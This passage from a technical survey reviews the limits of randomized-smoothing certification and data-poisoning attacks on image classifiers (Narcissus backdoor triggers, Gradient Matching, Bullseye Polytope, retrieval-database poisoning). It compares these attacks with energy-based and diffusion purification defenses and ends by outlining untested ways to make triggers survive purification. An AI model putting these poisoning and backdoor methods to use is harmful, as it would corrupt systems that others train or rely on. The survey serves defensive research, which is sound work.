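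Other kinds of noise are unlikely to solve this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proved a similar limit for any smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct vote. A method that uses more information about the base classifier could exceed the limit, but the one discussed in that paper is 100 times slower. In October 2026, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* still described converted ℓ2 certificates as the state of the art for ℓ∞ smoothing.

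Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4×4 block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so a version of an image with four times the width and height could tolerate four times the σ and have four times the certified ℓ2 radius. But √d also quadruples, so the ℓ∞ guarantee would stay the same.

### Thousands of samples and some abstentions

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. *RRISE* calculates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at that rate takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Adding a diffusion model makes certification slower. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second, so the 100,000 samples for one image take about two minutes, and the full test set takes two weeks on one graphics card. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast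 Certified Robustness* (2026) made certification nearly ten times faster by using a local linear approximation of the network to estimate the effect of the noise.

Predicting a label without a radius takes much less computation. With 100 samples, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image, but it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 samples and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions with a perturbation just inside the radius, which splits the votes almost evenly. The certificate remains true because the correct class still has a slight majority, but a defender who takes few samples will often get no answer.

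### Why the theorem doesn't cover every random purifier

The proof relies on a perturbation shifting a noise distribution of known shape by a known distance. The defender therefore has to add Gaussian noise directly to the input, and later steps may use only the noisy copy, though they can be random. DiffPure meets this condition if the defender takes a majority vote, but its noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 runs would certify a radius of only about 0.65. The successful attacks on DiffPure used perturbations of up to 1.74, well beyond that radius.

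Defense-GAN does not meet the condition, because its randomness only chooses the starting codes for a search that compares generated images with the exact input. If every search for an image ended at the same code, all the votes would agree, so p_A would be 1 and the formula would give an infinite radius. Yet a tiny change to the input could move the best code across a class border and flip every vote.

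Before a Langevin chain adds any Gaussian noise, its first step moves the image by an amount that depends on the energy gradient at that image. If the energy were flat, the gradient would be zero, and the 1,500 steps that Hill and colleagues used would add up to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.39. The theorem would then apply, but the chain wouldn't purify the image. With a real energy function, two nearby inputs follow different gradients and can move further apart, so the total noise doesn't determine how much the two sets of purified images overlap.

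Treating the first noise draw as the smoothing noise and all later steps as part of the base classifier would certify a radius of only about 0.04, even with a unanimous vote, because that draw has a standard deviation of just 0.01. Proving even that radius would require a bound on how far the first gradient step can separate two nearby images.

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, show what it takes to certify a purifier that uses the input repeatedly. Theirs starts from pure noise and pulls the image slightly towards the input at each reverse step. Because they know the strength of each pull, they can calculate how far a change to the input could shift that step, and compare the shift with the noise added there. They combine the steps using differential privacy, a theory of how much noisy outputs reveal about their input. If a purifier uses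 the input k times, with noise of effective strength σᵢ each time, the total protection equals that of a single σ given by

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₖ²

Using the input four times with σᵢ = 2, for example, gives the same protection as using it once with σ = 1. Once the purifier reaches its limit, it stops using the input. MimicDiffusion would have needed to track its use of the input in this way to be certified.

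On 250 ImageNet images, the method with extra voting labeled 46.8% correctly without abstaining at σ = 1.5, compared with 38.4% for one-step denoising. At σ = 1.0 it did slightly worse than one-step denoising (60.4% vs. 62.0%). These figures count certificates of any size, so they don't show whether the method certifies more images at useful radii. Most of the gain at σ = 1.5 probably comes from the voting, because an unguided multi-step purifier with the same number of votes reached 45.6%.

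## Cleaning poisoned training images with energy-based models

A test-time attacker studies the finished defense, then changes the image to be classified. In data poisoning, the attacker instead changes some of the images a classifier will learn from, so that the trained classifier behaves normally except where the attacker wants it to fail. Energy-based purifiers have very good published results against poisoning, but researchers have tested them much less severely against it than against test-time attacks.

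Poisoning is practical because people collect large training sets from the open internet. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) cites research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to. In clean-label poisoning, the altered images keep their correct labels and look normal. *SAGE* also cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of such images.

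### How a few hundred images mislead a classifier

Some poisons plant a trigger, also called a backdoor. The Narcissus attack finds a faint pattern that a network strongly associates with one class, such as frogs, and adds it to 500 training images of frogs. A classifier trained on those images learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a frog. If the attacker later adds the pattern to a picture of a truck, the classifier will label the truck a frog.

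Other poisons need no trigger and aim to get one chosen test image mislabeled. Gradient Matching picks a target image x* and a wrong label y*, then looks for small changes δᵢ to correctly labeled training images such that

Σᵢ ∇_θ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ∝ ∇_θ L(f(x*), y*)

The gradients here are with respect to the network's weights θ, so training on the altered images pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would, although the target never appears in the training set.

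Bullseye Polytope is an attack on pretrained networks that are being adapted to a small new dataset. It alters training images so that their features inside the network surround those of the target image. A classifier that learns the right label for the altered images then tends to give the target the same label.

### Langevin steps before training

*PureEBM* (Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) runs Langevin sampling on every training image, since the defender doesn't know which ones are poisoned. The sampling uses an energy-based model trained with the convergent method of Nijkamp and colleagues. An ordinary classifier then trains on the purified images and labels test images without purification.

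They use 150 sampling steps when the classifier trains from scratch, 500 when only the last layer of a pretrained network is retrained, and 1,000 when the whole pretrained network is fine-tuned. They support the choice of 150 with distance measurements. After 150 to 200 steps, a purified poisoned image was closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version, and further sampling mostly moved it away from both.

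The same group added a diffusion purifier in a larger study, *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). It adds noise for 75 of the usual 1,000 diffusion steps, or 125 for pretrained networks, and then removes it. The diffusion model trains only on the first 250 noise levels, because a purifier never has to generate an image from pure noise.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned and a budget of 8/255. For Gradient Matching, attack success is the share of 100 target images that received the attacker's label. For Narcissus, it is the share of test images from other classes that the trigger moved into the target class. The table gives this share as an average over the ten classes and for the worst class.

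| Defense | Gradient Matching | Natural accuracy | Narcissus, average | Narcissus, worst class | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94.8% | 44.0% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Energy-based, 150 steps | 1% | 93.0% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 92.9% |
| Diffusion, 75 steps | 0% | 90.9% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 91.0% |
| JPEG compression, setting 75 | 2% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 4.1% | 92.9% |

Energy-based purification reduced natural accuracy by two percentage points and almost eliminated both attacks. The remaining 1.4% success rate for Narcissus is probably mostly ordinary error. A classifier with 93% accuracy mislabels 7% of images even without an attack, so each of the nine wrong classes receives a little under 1% of images on average.

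But JPEG compression did nearly as well. JPEG discards fine detail without using a learned model of natural images, so these poisons must be fragile. The generative models had a clearer advantage on harder problems. On the larger CINIC-10 dataset, Narcissus succeeded 62.1% of the time without a defense, 18.9% with JPEG, 7.7% with the energy model and 4.8% with the diffusion model. In the hardest Bullseye Polytope test, where the attacker knew the pretrained network, the energy model reduced the attack's success from 98% to 6%, while natural accuracy fell from 70.1% to 65.0%. JPEG reduced success to 8%, but natural accuracy fell to 50.4%.

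In a test with a classifier that trains in only ten epochs, Narcissus succeeded 76.4% of the time without purification, 10.6% after 25 Langevin steps and 2.2% after 50. At test time, the same type of sampler had given almost no robustness in its first 100 steps at the same budget. The results differ because the test-time attacker used BPDA and EOT to account for the sampler, whereas these poisons were made for unpurified training.

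### When the poison is stronger

Bhat and colleagues also let the attacker poison 10% of CIFAR-10 by putting the trigger on every training image of one class. Narcissus then succeeded 52.5% of the time against the energy-based purifier, 6.4% against the diffusion purifier and 17.0% against heavy JPEG compression. Also doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 raised these figures to 77.5%, 69.4% and 79.3%. Alternating between the two generative models five times worked best, but the attack still succeeded 53.8% of the time, and finding good settings took an extensive search.

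The number of copies probably matters because a classifier can learn a pattern that is too faint to see in any one image. Suppose purification leaves half of an 8/255 trigger, or about 0.016 per pixel, along with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. The noise hides the trigger in a single image, but averaging shrinks the noise to about 0.0045 over 500 images and 0.0014 over 5,000. The trigger is also at full strength at test time, because nobody purifies the test images.

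An attacker could also amplify the trigger at test time, as the original Narcissus attack does. Both studies left out this step, which would be a natural way to exploit a classifier that had learned only a weakened version of the trigger.

### Training the purifier on poisoned images

A defender who cannot trust the training set may also have no clean images for training the generative model. Pooladzandi and colleagues tested an extreme case by training the energy model on CIFAR-10 with every image carrying the Narcissus trigger for its class. The model gave poisoned images energies much closer to those of clean ones, as expected if it had learned that the triggers were normal. The attack still succeeded only 1.4% of the time when the classifier was trained from scratch.

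The result was weaker for fine-tuned networks. With 2.5% of the fine-tuning images poisoned, average attack success was 1.6% with a clean energy model and 7.9% with the poisoned one, while success on the worst class rose from 4.8% to 39.6%. With another energy model, trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and clean ImageNet images, attack success on the worst class reached 66.6% when 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. The claim that poisoned models remain universal purifiers therefore holds on average in some settings, but not for every class.

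Bhat and colleagues found a similar limit at 16/255. Training the energy model on poisons of that size raised average attack success from 8.7% to 17.7%. For the diffusion model, attack success fell from 4.6% to 2.9%, but natural accuracy dropped by more than six points.

The content of the generative model's training images also made little difference to poison removal. A public diffusion model trained on pictures of butterflies cut Narcissus's success on CIFAR-10 to 1.7%, with 87.8% natural accuracy. In Du and colleagues' test-time experiments, however, a diffusion model trained on pictures of food was far less robust than one trained on CIFAR-10. Noise and mild smoothing are probably enough to destroy these poisons, in which case the tests hardly depend on what the purifier has learned about natural images.

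### Cost and later methods

Purifying CIFAR-10 took 923 seconds with the energy model and 4,181 seconds with the diffusion model on a TPU v3, compared with 3,690 seconds to train one classifier. These times exclude training the generative model. The defender purifies the dataset once and can then train any number of classifiers on it. Each image goes through 150 Langevin steps, while the test-time defense of Hill and colleagues uses 225,000 steps (150 runs of 1,500) to label one image.

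*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) replaces sampling with a single pass through an autoencoder and reports that this is more than 50 times faster. The encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8×8 grid of vectors, each vector is replaced with the nearest of 512 learned vectors, and the decoder turns the result back into an image. With this defense, the Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope attacks never succeeded, and the Narcissus attack succeeded 1.6% of the time, with 94.6% natural accuracy.

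Branch and colleagues write that attackers cannot bypass this bottleneck, but they tested only the same three standard poisons. Choosing the nearest vector has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, an obstacle of the kind BPDA gets around. It is also puzzling that they describe the reconstructions as nearly lossless, since a grid of 64 choices from 512 vectors holds only 72 bytes.

Han and colleagues remove suspicious images instead of repairing them. Their 2026 method compares each training image with a small set that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every triggerless test and discarded less than 2% of the data. But the method needs an expert who has already found a few poisoned images.

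Purification helps less when the harm doesn't come from a perturbation. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) describes attacks on an image database that an AI system searches before answering questions. Diffusion purification lowered the success rate of perturbed images by about 65 percentage points. Against a "dirty-label" attack, which doesn't rely on perturbations, it lowered the success rate by 27 points at the search stage and only 4 points in the final answers. Purification also reduced accuracy without any attack from 82% to 70%, and cleaning 335,135 images took about 23 hours on four graphics cards.

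Some poisons are designed to make a dataset useless for training, and *ECLIPSE* (2024) uses diffusion purification against them. Bhat and colleagues tested one such poison, which cut a classifier's accuracy to 11.5%. Cleaning the images with their energy model raised accuracy to 85.2%, but simply converting them to greyscale raised it to 81.3%.

### A guarantee for small changes to the dataset

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, extended denoised smoothing to training data. They added Gaussian noise to the whole training set, denoised it with a diffusion model and trained a classifier, then repeated this with fresh noise and combined the classifiers' predictions by voting. The smoothing theorem applies to the entire dataset instead of a single image. Training 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers took 1.7 days of GPU time,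 and their accuracy on clean images ranged from 58% to 92%, depending on the noise level.

The guarantee covers only small changes. At 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 classifiers certifies a radius of only about 3.2σ. If an attacker changes 500 images by the full 8/255, the combined change has a Euclidean length of about 39, more than ten times the certified radius at σ = 1.

Training a single classifier on denoised images provides no certificate, but it reduced the success rates of seven attacks to between 0% and 16%. Noise of only σ = 0.1 cut the success rate of one Bullseye Polytope attack from 100% to 4% and lowered natural accuracy by 0.2 points. Hong and colleagues conclude that researchers need to develop stronger clean-label attacks.

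### A harder task for the attacker, but an easier test

A poisoner must finalize the altered images before the defender draws any noise, and possibly before the defender has chosen a purifier. The perturbation must survive the purifier's random sampling and then influence a training run whose starting weights, image order and network design the poisoner doesn't control. An attacker who alters test images only has to fool a classifier whose weights are already fixed and known.

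This makes the attacker's optimization much harder, since every change to the poison affects the classifier only through a complete training run. But with hundreds of poisoned images, the perturbation only has to survive on average, so the attacker doesn't need to predict each random draw. EOT is designed to find such perturbations.

Bhat and colleagues built a Narcissus attack that takes the energy model into account. Narcissus first trains a surrogate classifier, then optimizes the trigger against it. They inserted 50 Langevin steps into one or both stages and differentiated through them. The table gives average attack success for the three classes they tested.

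| Stage that includes the energy model | No defense | Energy-based purification |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| Optimizing the trigger | 46.8% | 1.3% |
| Training the surrogate | 20.1% | 1.6% |
| Both | 3.0% | 1.6% |

They take this as evidence that the defense is robust to informed attackers. However, knowing about the purifier gave the attacker no advantage, which may mean that the optimization failed. Song and colleagues' attack through PixelDefend also failed, but BPDA later broke that defense. The poisoning test covered only three classes and one type of poison, and simulated only a third of the defender's steps.

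The gradients may also have been uninformative. Hill, Mitchell and Du helped the group with its energy-model code. If the group's network used leaky ReLU activations, as the original test-time defense did, these gradients would have been no better than BPDA's. Pooladzandi and colleagues also repeat the chaos argument, which the exact-gradient attack has since weakened.

That attack found perturbations within 8/255 that still misled a classifier after 1,500 steps, ten times as many as PureEBM uses when training from scratch. Such perturbations might not work as poisons, but a Narcissus trigger is a pattern that a network associates with a class, so an obvious next test is to optimize one to survive sampling. The test would use a smooth energy network, the full number of steps and averaging over many random runs.

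Another promising approach for an attacker is to build the trigger from smooth changes over large areas. JPEG compression keeps such changes, and they survived diffusion purification in Kassis and colleagues' test-time attack. Neither PureEBM nor PureGen was tested against a poison designed this way.
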